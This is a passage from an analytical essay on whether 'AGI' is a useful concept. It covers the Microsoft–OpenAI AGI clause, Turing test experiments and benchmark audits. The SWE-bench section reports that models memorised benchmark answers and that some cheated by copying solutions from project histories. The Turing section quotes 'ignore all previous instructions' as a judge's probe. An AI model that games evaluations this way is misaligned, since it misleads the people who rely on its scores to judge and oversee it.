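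The main evidence on the other side is that people who score well on one cognitive test tend to score well on others, which many psychologists explain by a common factor called *g*. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan disputes this explanation and thinks IQ tests mostly measure what a culture values at the time. Schoolchildren now pass calculus, which was beyond almost everyone a few centuries ago, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than the adults of that time. They have inherited more knowledge and spend less time learning to grow food.

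Even if *g* is real in people, machines may have nothing like it. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that beat the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised common types of question, such as finding the next number in a series, and could do nothing else.

In *Turing cycles*, Magnus applies this kind of doubt to the *Nature* Comment. He thinks some of its argument is wrong, but he objects more to its question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. The history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one thing. Magnus calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so he thinks the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

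These objections are good against the view that intelligence is a single inner quantity, but weaker against a behavioural definition, which only needs a range of tasks. Training for sprints may make a decathlete slower over 1,500 metres, but some athletes are still clearly better all-rounders than others.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, try to measure generality without assuming any such quantity. They accept that intelligence may be a family of loosely related abilities. They also report that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, than on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Their definition of a model's generality is an average:

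E(M) = the mean of f(M, t), over tasks t drawn from Q.

Here f(M, t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution that sets how often each task comes up. Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each design a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first aims for good average performance and gets a versatile robot. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and can't find one that suits all three sports. Dhar and colleagues stipulate these outcomes, so the story illustrates their view without supporting it.

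An average also hides which tasks a system fails. Dhar and colleagues therefore look at how success falls as tasks get harder, and they prefer a system that handles easy tasks and does worse on harder ones to one whose successes are scattered. That is sensible, given models that win olympiad medals and fail at routine chores. But their formula divides 1 by a measure of how widely the successes spread along the scale of difficulty, so a more capable system can score lower. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder would score about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 2 would score about 1.2. The score is therefore useful only alongside a separate measure of capability.

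Neither formula specifies the score at which AGI begins. A model might average 0.6 under one choice of Q and 0.4 under another, and nothing in the mathematics makes 0.5 the threshold. Gopnik and Magnus therefore have good reason to doubt that generality starts at a particular level, though they do not show that it is an illusion.

According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability, so his threshold requires no minimum score. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although they could barely produce a coherent sentence. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system which masters it can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. He argues that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning, unlike people, who can lose their speech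 to brain damage and still be able to play chess. If he is right, there is a real boundary, but barely articulate models had already crossed it, so we learn little about what a system does well from knowing that it has crossed it too.

### A label that fits but may not matter

Philosophers sometimes say, following Plato, that a good concept "cuts nature at its joints", meaning that it groups things that have much else in common. "Bird" is a good concept because if we know that an animal is a bird, we can infer that it has feathers and hatched from an egg. "Things that weigh more than two kilograms" is at least as precise, but we can infer almost nothing else about the things in that category. Someone can therefore accept that GPT-4 is a human-level AGI, in the ordinary meaning of the words, and think that we can infer very little from this.

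Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", because there is no reason to think that people are the pinnacle of intelligence. On one version of this view, humans are important because they can keep developing new technology without any obvious limit, and might eventually build a superintelligence. A better threshold would then be the capacity for open-ended development. A system has this capacity if human researchers could stop work and the system, given only time and some maintenance of its data centres, would go on to reach any level of ability in any field. It need not be superintelligent when it crosses the threshold, but its progress from then on depends on the speed of machines instead of people.

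GPT-4 was well below this threshold, since it would not have improved without more human research, however long OpenAI left it running. Astra is a harder case because OpenAI said that other models played a significant role in supervising its training, which Axios reports was a first for the company. But those models were helping with a project that people ran, which is far from showing that Astra could continue the research alone.

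The threshold is also less definite than it looks. A system could improve by making random changes to itself and keeping the ones that work. We could rate its decisions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means making the better choice about 76 per cent of the time. If the system started 1,000 points below an average person, gained its first 100 points in a week, and took five times as long for each further 100 as for the last, it would need about 47,000 years to catch up. It would still qualify, because it never stops improving. Natural selection would qualify too, since it produced scientists without any human research. The definition therefore needs a time limit, perhaps a few years, which someone has to choose.

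Another difficulty is that individual people would not meet this threshold. Humanity as a whole can keep inventing things, but one accountant alone in a laboratory probably can't. This is a reason to call the threshold something else, such as "transformative AI", and to keep "AGI" for human-level breadth, though it doesn't make the threshold a worse guide to what matters.

### The dispute about moving goalposts

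People who think that language models have been at least a weak form of AGI for years often accuse their critics of moving the goalposts. Musser partly supports them, writing that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, and that the field used to redraw the boundary to exclude machines after each advance, such as victory at chess or Go. Early enthusiasts used the term to contrast general systems with narrow ones such as Deep Blue. A general system could play chess, discuss the game, and then change the subject to Descartes, which is roughly what a language model can do.

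But other early definitions were stricter. Gubrud's required a system that could replace people in industry and the military, and another familiar one required a machine that could learn to do any job a person can do. GPT-4 met neither, so people could deny that it was AGI without changing these definitions.

Changing a test can also be reasonable. When models passed bar exams but could not do a lawyer's job, it was right to conclude that the exams had been a poor guide. The change is unfair if critics choose each new test only after seeing which ones the machine has passed. Marcus and Brundage avoided this fault by fixing their list in 2024. Forrester has a better case against the list's contents than against its timing.

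The threshold can even move without anyone changing the definition. Suppose AGI means a system that can do the jobs people give to freelancers online. A client who would have paid someone in 2022 to summarise a report can now ask ChatGPT, so that job never appears on a freelancing site. The jobs still on offer are mostly the ones that models can't do, so the latest model will always seem to fall short. A fair comparison needs a list of jobs fixed at a particular date.

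### The AGI clause

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what "AGI" meant. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI included a clause that would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created AGI. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes the clause's definition, which matches the one in OpenAI's charter. Fortune (2025) paraphrases OpenAI's public definition as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as or better than a human. Unlike the charter's definition, that wording leaves out physical work and requires only that a system match humans, so a system could meet it and still fail the charter's.

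OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, even though it stood to gain from the decision, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft secured access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that reached AGI, but OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). The panel dealt with OpenAI's conflict of interest but did not make the definition any clearer.

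This arrangement lasted six months, until the companies dropped the clause on 27 April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032 that is no longer exclusive. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

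OpenAI and Microsoft had the money and the incentive to find a workable test for AGI, but they ended up using calendar dates. That is good evidence that the term is hard to use in a contract, though vagueness was not the only reason for the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon prompted the talks. Lawmakers face a similar problem. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

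### The declarations of September 2026

By the time OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, the company could use the term "AGI" without affecting its payments to Microsoft. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of Brockman's press briefing that day. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

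Three days later, Huang wrote without hedging that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's campus there. Huang's post mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that trained Astra and the 400,000 to come. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. TechSpot notes that Huang's announcement in March had instead cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

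The AGI Society complained that neither man defined the term, but Brockman arguably did. The Next Web says he used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as "systems generally smarter than humans". That phrase is OpenAI's but is separate from the charter's definition, which is about economically valuable work. Even if Brockman had that phrase in mind, the Society is right in substance, because the phrase gives no way to check the claim. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, in comments to Information Age, asked which humans it refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with what tools.

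Johnson does not believe that Astra is an AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. If that is right, a confident denial is no better supported than Huang's claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales more helpfully made a prediction that someone could test. He said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

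### Whether "AGI" is vague in the way "life" and "health" are

One reply is that many useful concepts have no exact boundary. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but not about dogs or stones. Nobody can say how many aches and pains make a person unhealthy, but doctors still need the idea of health.

The reply works best against Gopnik and Magnus, because health is also a mix of different things. It covers eyesight, blood pressure and mood, no single quantity explains them all, and a treatment for one can harm another. Doctors can still often tell which of two patients is healthier. However, whether someone is healthy doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer. A marathon runner with diabetes is healthy in one sense and not in another, and a language model with uneven abilities may be a similar case.

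The reply does not address the worry that "AGI" picks out nothing important, because that worry is not about vagueness. "Alive" is useful because living things have much else in common. A defender of "AGI" would have to show that systems with human-level breadth also have something else in common, such as the ability to take over most office jobs. GPT-4 was broad in Agüera y Arcas's sense but could not take over most office jobs.

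The companies' self-interest doesn't make "AGI" an empty term, just as printing "healthy" on boxes of sugary cereal doesn't make health less real. But when money depends on a vague concept, institutions tend to replace it with something they can check. Life insurers ask about smoking and blood pressure, and OpenAI and Microsoft now use dates and a cap in place of "AGI".

People also use "AGI" with quite different meanings, which is mostly not true of "life". GPT-4 plainly meets Agüera y Arcas's standard and plainly fails the one in OpenAI's charter, so the disagreement about whether it is AGI largely disappears once people say which standard they mean. The models of late 2026 are harder to judge because they may be close to the line even on a single, clearly stated standard.

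## What the Turing test results show

The Turing test is the oldest clearly stated standard for machine intelligence, and some language models have now passed versions of it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments by two cognitive scientists, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. (Leon Bergen, who helped to write the *Nature* Comment, is someone else.)

### The tests of GPT-4

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen describe a test on a public website. A visitor acting as judge chatted with one partner for up to five minutes, then said whether it was a person or a machine. The partner could be another visitor, the old chatbot ELIZA, or GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with one of many different prompts. Across 4,730 games, judges identified real people as human 66 per cent of the time and ELIZA 22 per cent. GPT-3.5's rate ranged from 5 to 20 per cent and GPT-4's from 6 to almost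 50 per cent, depending on the prompt. In the best prompt, Jones and Bergen told GPT-4 to be a sassy young person who typed mostly in lower case, misspelt words, knew little and was bad at maths.

The website's visitors were unpaid and came through social media, and some pretended to be machines for fun. Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a more controlled test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, which pays research participants, and assigned them to groups at random. Each person played one five-minute game, again with a single partner. Both GPT models got an updated version of the best prompt. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent.

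The paper's title overstates the result. Judges who talked to GPT-4 identified it no better than chance, but judges who talked to people answered "human" significantly more often than those who talked to GPT-4. A judge who performed like these participants and met people and GPT-4 equally often would correctly identify about 67 per cent of the people and 46 per cent of the machines. Overall accuracy would be 56.5 per cent, which is poor but better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

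Oddly, GPT-3.5 also did about as well as GPT-4, a much stronger model. On the website, GPT-3.5 had scored only 14 per cent with a similar prompt, though in just 28 games. A test whose results change this much from one group of judges to another is a poor measure of what a model can do.

### Judge, human and machine in one session

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen released the results of a three-party test that is closer to Turing's. The judge types to a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then must pick which one is the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the final version of the paper, adds a longer experiment.

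Jones and Bergen first ran the test with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, and then with 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human competing against the machine. Games lasted up to five minutes. For the longer experiment, they recruited another 205 people from Prolific, and every game lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead.

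Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

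| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, plain | 26 | 47 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28 | 42 | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17 | 25 | not tested |

Across the two five-minute studies, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the persona and 36 per cent with the plain prompt. Llama, a model from Meta, won 56 per cent with the persona and 38 per cent without it. ELIZA won 23 per cent and GPT-4o 21 per cent.

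In this design, the judge chooses which of two participants, a person and a machine, is the human. A judge who couldn't tell them apart would pick the machine as the human half the time, so a perfect imitation should score about 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent, so judges picked the real person in only 27 per cent of games. They had noticed some difference between the two and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

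Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 was therefore distinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so if two real people competed, one of them might win regularly. That seems right. Turing's criterion also counts the interrogator's mistakes, so it would be strange to fail a machine for causing too many.

In the longer games, judges still mistook the models for humans more than half the time, though the extra time may have helped a little. Among people from Prolific, Llama's rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent, but with about 150 games in each condition, a drop of that size could easily be chance. GPT-5's rate of 59 per cent was only marginally above 50. It was lower than GPT-4.5's rate, either because the model was different or because the judges had more time.

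### Whether the persona disqualifies the result

The persona prompt doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges. GPT-4o probably scored low because it also lacked the persona. Popular AI (2026), in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, points out that Jones and Bergen did not give GPT-4o the persona in this test, so its score can't fairly be compared with those of the winners. In an earlier two-party test with a persona, judges took GPT-4o for a human 77 per cent of the time.

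One can reasonably argue that the persona undermines the result. The plain prompt had already told the model its goal, and the human players had no script. Working out how to seem human is arguably part of what the game tests, and Jones and Bergen did this for the model, after trying five prompts on seven models. They accept that even very capable models could not easily work it out themselves.

The persona also lowers judges' expectations, because a shy teenager can give short answers and not know things. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) criticise the prompt in the GPT-4 tests for this in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They compare the persona to that of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose pose as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy may have made judges more tolerant of its limited conversation. Goostman's promoters also claimed that it had passed the Turing test.

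Jones and Bergen argue, however, that every program needs instructions from somebody, and that a language model with no prompt would fail trivially because it would identify itself as an AI. Developers could also train a model to adopt the same persona without a prompt, and it would be odd if that turned a fail into a pass. The prompt did not contain answers to the judges' questions, so the model had to work out how a shy young person would reply to them.

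The second case is stronger if the question is what the model can do. Block's refined definition, for example, requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, and a system that replies sensibly when told how has that capacity. But the result does not show that GPT-4.5 knew how it came across to people, or that it could have planned the deception on its own. These experiments also don't show whether later models could, since GPT-5 was tested only with the persona.

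### What judges asked and how they decided

Few judges asked questions like Turing's sonnet, sum and chess problem. In the three-party test, 61 per cent of the five-minute games included small talk, such as about the other player's day or job, and 50 per cent included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. They also had little time for follow-up questions, as the typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge.

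The reasons judges gave most often were the style of the writing (27 per cent) and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), and many said they just had a feeling. In the 2024 test, too, far more judges mentioned style than knowledge or reasoning.

The questions judges asked most often were not the most effective. Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences, perhaps because the training data contains so much writing about these subjects. They did best when they typed nonsense or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did, and those who did may simply have been better judges. Students asked more questions about logic and maths than the participants from Prolific and were more accurate, but they were also more accurate with nearly every other kind of question.

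Judges were unusually likely to be right when they identified a player as human because the player did not know something, which is strange for a test of intelligence.

### Passing without intelligence and failing with it

ELIZA shows how a system can win without being intelligent. Judges picked it as the human over a real person in 23 per cent of the five-minute games. Some did so because it did not behave like the AI systems they knew; one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". On the 2023 website, some people thought it was too bad to be a modern AI, and it did better than every version of GPT-3.5. As early as 1991, the program that won the first Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, fooled judges partly by imitating human typing errors, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning.

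Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of this sort can't explain a pass in the three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with, not merely plausible. But if judges are wrong about how people write, a machine that matches their expectations can beat people who don't. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest this is how GPT-4.5 outscored humans. ELIZA's low overall rate is better evidence that crude tricks are not enough.

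The judge's expectations matter even when the judge is a language model. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who had not taken part in the earlier tests read transcripts of them. All three groups judged the best GPT-4 persona to be human more often than they judged the real humans to be.

An intelligent machine can also fail the test by answering too quickly and correctly to pass for a person. *Learning to Play* gives the example of a machine that does complicated sums quickly and correctly, and observes that the test discourages a machine from appearing too clever. Jones and Bergen delayed the models' replies so that their speed would not give them away, and in the GPT-4 tests they told the model not to be too knowledgeable.

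GPT-4.5's two scores are the clearest evidence against using the test as a definition. With the same weights, the model won 36 per cent of games with one prompt and 73 per cent with the other. It is hard to believe that it was unintelligent in the first set of games and intelligent in the second. If passing were necessary for intelligence, the people who lost to GPT-4.5 would also not count as intelligent.

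Turing may never have meant for anyone to run his test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that his several versions of the test were steps in a thought experiment about the power of digital computers, and that practical contests became popular only in the 1990s. If so, flaws in the contests do not undermine his argument, but they still matter when someone cites a contest as proof that a machine is intelligent.

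### Longer and harder tests

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely. They ran the three-party game 37 times with GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and set no time limit. They also ran 37 games in which a man imitated a woman, as Turing's criterion requires for comparison. They used non-expert judges and barred computer scientists and philosophers from the machine games. Only one of the 37 judges mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. Judges typically took more than five minutes in both games.

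This is much worse than GPT-4's 54 per cent, but the length of the test may not be the reason. The model was a different version, and the judges could compare it directly with a person, unlike those in the GPT-4 test. Temtsin and colleagues describe an earlier three-party test of ChatGPT-4 that lasted only seven minutes, in which the judge still identified the machine in nine of ten games. They conclude that claims of a pass are premature. That is fair for GPT-4, but a test of GPT-4-Turbo can't refute the results for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

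The test is also harder to pass when the judges know the person being imitated. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one author's messages to build a system that imitated that author, and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. Judges chose the system over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so the study is too small to show whether the imitation worked. The rules also made the system harder to detect, because players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask what someone had given them for their birthday.

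People who bet on AGI usually want a tougher test. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* includes the criterion that the system can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial test. Players can send images and audio as well as text, and judges are told to ask interesting and difficult questions. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, a two-hour conversation would allow about 176 messages instead of 22.

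The Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* has a low pass mark. At least half of the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20 per cent of the human players, so with five human players, those judges need to rate it above only one. The test is difficult because all the humans are trying to make the machine fail. In February 2025, the median forecast for a pass was December 2028.

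Manifold's prediction market *AGI When?* suggests another model, the bet that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor in 2002. Kurzweil wins if a machine passes the test by 2029. Three judges each interview the machine and three people, for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must be at least as good as that of two of the three people. This is a demanding standard for deception, but with only three judges, one unusually gullible judge could greatly affect the result.

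None of the experiments above meets these conditions. Jones and Bergen's judges were laypeople who had no training in what to ask and no reward for being right. The judges' self-reported knowledge of language models made no consistent difference in the three-party tests, but this doesn't show how experts would perform. Jones and Bergen recommend trying expert judges, rewards, practice and games lasting an hour or more.

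### What a pass supports

If thinking is defined as passing the Turing test, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would qualify under the five- and fifteen-minute versions with lay judges, provided they are allowed a persona. GPT-4 would not, since it passed only the easier two-party version and a closely related model failed the three-party one. But there is no good reason to prefer these versions to a two-hour test with experts, which might give a different result. Even a machine that qualified would not necessarily be an AGI, because these judges mostly tested one task, chatting to a stranger.

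If the game is only a source of evidence, a pass is evidence of an ability to the extent that a system without that ability would probably have failed. A system that lost track of conversations or misread jokes would have had trouble winning most of its games, so the results are good evidence that the models can handle casual talk. They are poor evidence about abilities the judges did not test. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, but it could still win 59 per cent of its games because a 15-minute chat does not require remembering the previous week.

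The results are even weaker evidence about what produces the conversation. A few minutes of sensible talk can rule out Block's complete lookup table, but can't so easily rule out his hybrid of stored conversations and tricks, especially if the persona is a shy young person making small talk. Two hours of hard, unfamiliar questions would be much more likely to expose such a machine.

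## Whether test scores carry over to new problems and long work

People who think language models are already generally intelligent rely heavily on test results. Critics often accept the results but deny that they mean much. They suspect that a model which answers published questions well may do badly on a problem unlike any in its training, or on a job that lasts a week. Several researchers have built tests to check this.

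### Why an exam pass means less for a model

Examiners can infer that a person who passes a bar exam could also advise a client, because they know roughly how people pass such exams. The same inference may not hold for a model, because it can pass in other ways.

A model may have trained on an enormous number of questions similar to those on the test. This is a legitimate way to learn, but no law student has worked through every past paper from every jurisdiction. As a model practises more kinds of question, its score becomes weaker evidence of how well it would handle kinds it hasn't practised.

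The training data may also include the test itself, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers gather text from the web, where public tests are posted, often alongside discussions of the answers. Even a partly memorized detail of an answer may be enough to help the model.

A developer can tune a model to a test without seeing any of its questions. If a company tries many mixtures of training data and keeps the one that gives the best score on a well-known benchmark, some of the gain will be specific to that benchmark.

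### The coding tests that OpenAI abandoned

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether a model could do a programmer's work. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. It passes if its fix satisfies automated tests that it cannot see.

By early 2026 the best score had risen to 80.9 per cent and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's engineers judged 59.4 per cent of these problems faulty, mostly because their checks were too strict. In one, the checks require a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the report, so a correct repair that uses another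 name fails. Other problems had checks for features that their reports did not mention.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the problems or repairs from memory, and Google's model needed only a problem's reference number.

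Faulty problems lower scores, while memorised answers raise them. OpenAI's audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems. If nobody could solve those without having seen the answers, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and a score of 95 per cent would mainly be evidence that the model had memorised answers.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on whose public tasks the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The company withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. The top score implies that models passed some of these, because a model that failed them all could have scored at most about 70 per cent. Some tasks had checks too weak to catch an incomplete repair, which would help to explain the passes. The Decoder's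 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15 to 24 per cent, but says that passing them requires guessing what the maintainers wanted or having memorised their code.

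The rise from 23 to 80 per cent is a poor measure of how much better models have become at programming, though this evidence doesn't show that they can't program. OpenAI deserves some credit for the first audit, since part of the evidence was against its own model. Keeping the questions secret would deal with contamination, but a model that has practised on a million bug reports would still have a large advantage on a secret set of bug reports, and its score may be a poor guide to how well it does a different kind of task.

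### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, tried to take this advantage into account in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill is not the same as intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or giving the system enough practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a simplified form:

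intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of (skill gained × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

- Skill gained is how well the system ends up doing the task.
- Difficulty of generalising is how far the situations in the test differ from those in which the system practised. If the test merely repeats the practice, it is close to zero.
- Prior knowledge is whatever the system already had when it started, whether it came from evolution or from a programmer.
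- Experience is the practice it then gets.

Suppose a person and a program both learn a card game to a skill of 0.8, and the difficulty of generalising is 0.5 for each. Multiplying skill by difficulty gives 0.4 for both. If the person needed 4 units of knowledge and experience and the program needed 400, dividing by those amounts gives the person a score of 0.1 and the program 0.001. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Chollet's full version uses the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's measure does, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

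Chen and colleagues would treat the two players as equals, since they think it doesn't matter how long a skill took to learn. That is right for many purposes; a client, for example, doesn't care how long their lawyer took to qualify. But Chollet's measure is useful even to someone who defines intelligence purely by performance, because efficient learners are the ones we should expect to cope with a job nobody has trained them for.

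### Puzzles that only need a child's knowledge

Chollet also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed so that people and machines start with roughly the same knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to delete every shape except the largest and turn that one red. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles rely only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

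Language models did very poorly on the ARC-AGI puzzles for years. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. That December, an early version of o3, which wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered, scored 75.7 per cent, although OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format but harder rules, which may interact or depend on context. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, though the average person got only about 60 per cent right. The best models at first scored only a few per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 54 per cent in December 2025, and in February 2026 Google reported 84.6 per cent for a version of Gemini 3.

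The models' scores probably reflect both some learned ability to reason about new problems and some practice on similar puzzles. The test puzzles were secret, but their format was public, so a company could generate as many practice puzzles as it liked. Chollet's measure counts such practice in the denominator, but outsiders don't know how much of it there was.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the earlier format with simple two-dimensional, turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

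ARC Prize, which runs the tests, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* how it set the human standard. It had about 500 members of the public play, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished, and a model scores higher if it finishes in fewer actions. This rewards quick learning, because a player who hasn't understood the game wastes moves.

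ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100. From the game logs, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the testers who helped to set this standard averaged 48 per cent on the public games. The choice of comparison group makes a large difference here too. A model that scored 60 per cent would be well short of the standard but above the testers' estimated average.

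Scores were very low at first. GPT-5.5 got 0.4 per cent, and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8. Then in September GPT-6 Astra got 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 with another. *General capability and capabilities generally* points out that a benchmark can usually rank models, but the same step in score can reflect a large gain in ability or almost none, so these results don't show that Astra is eight times as good as Sol. The change is still remarkable for a test that was only six months old.

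### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. In July, OpenAI examined the official harness and found that it also stopped showing the model the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning between requests. When the history grows too long, this harness replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction.

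ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at several settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

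OpenAI argues that the harness should count as part of the system being judged, because it trains its models to use their earlier thoughts and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. If those thoughts are discarded after every move, the model can lose its plan. When OpenAI turned on both features for GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize instead wants to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what is worth writing down.

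A behavioural definition favours OpenAI on this point if it applies to the whole product. The adapter is a general-purpose memory and contains nothing about the games. The case would be different if the harness included a maze solver that OpenAI's engineers had written. In a separate trial where Astra could run its own code, it wrote its own maze solvers and other tools. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help.

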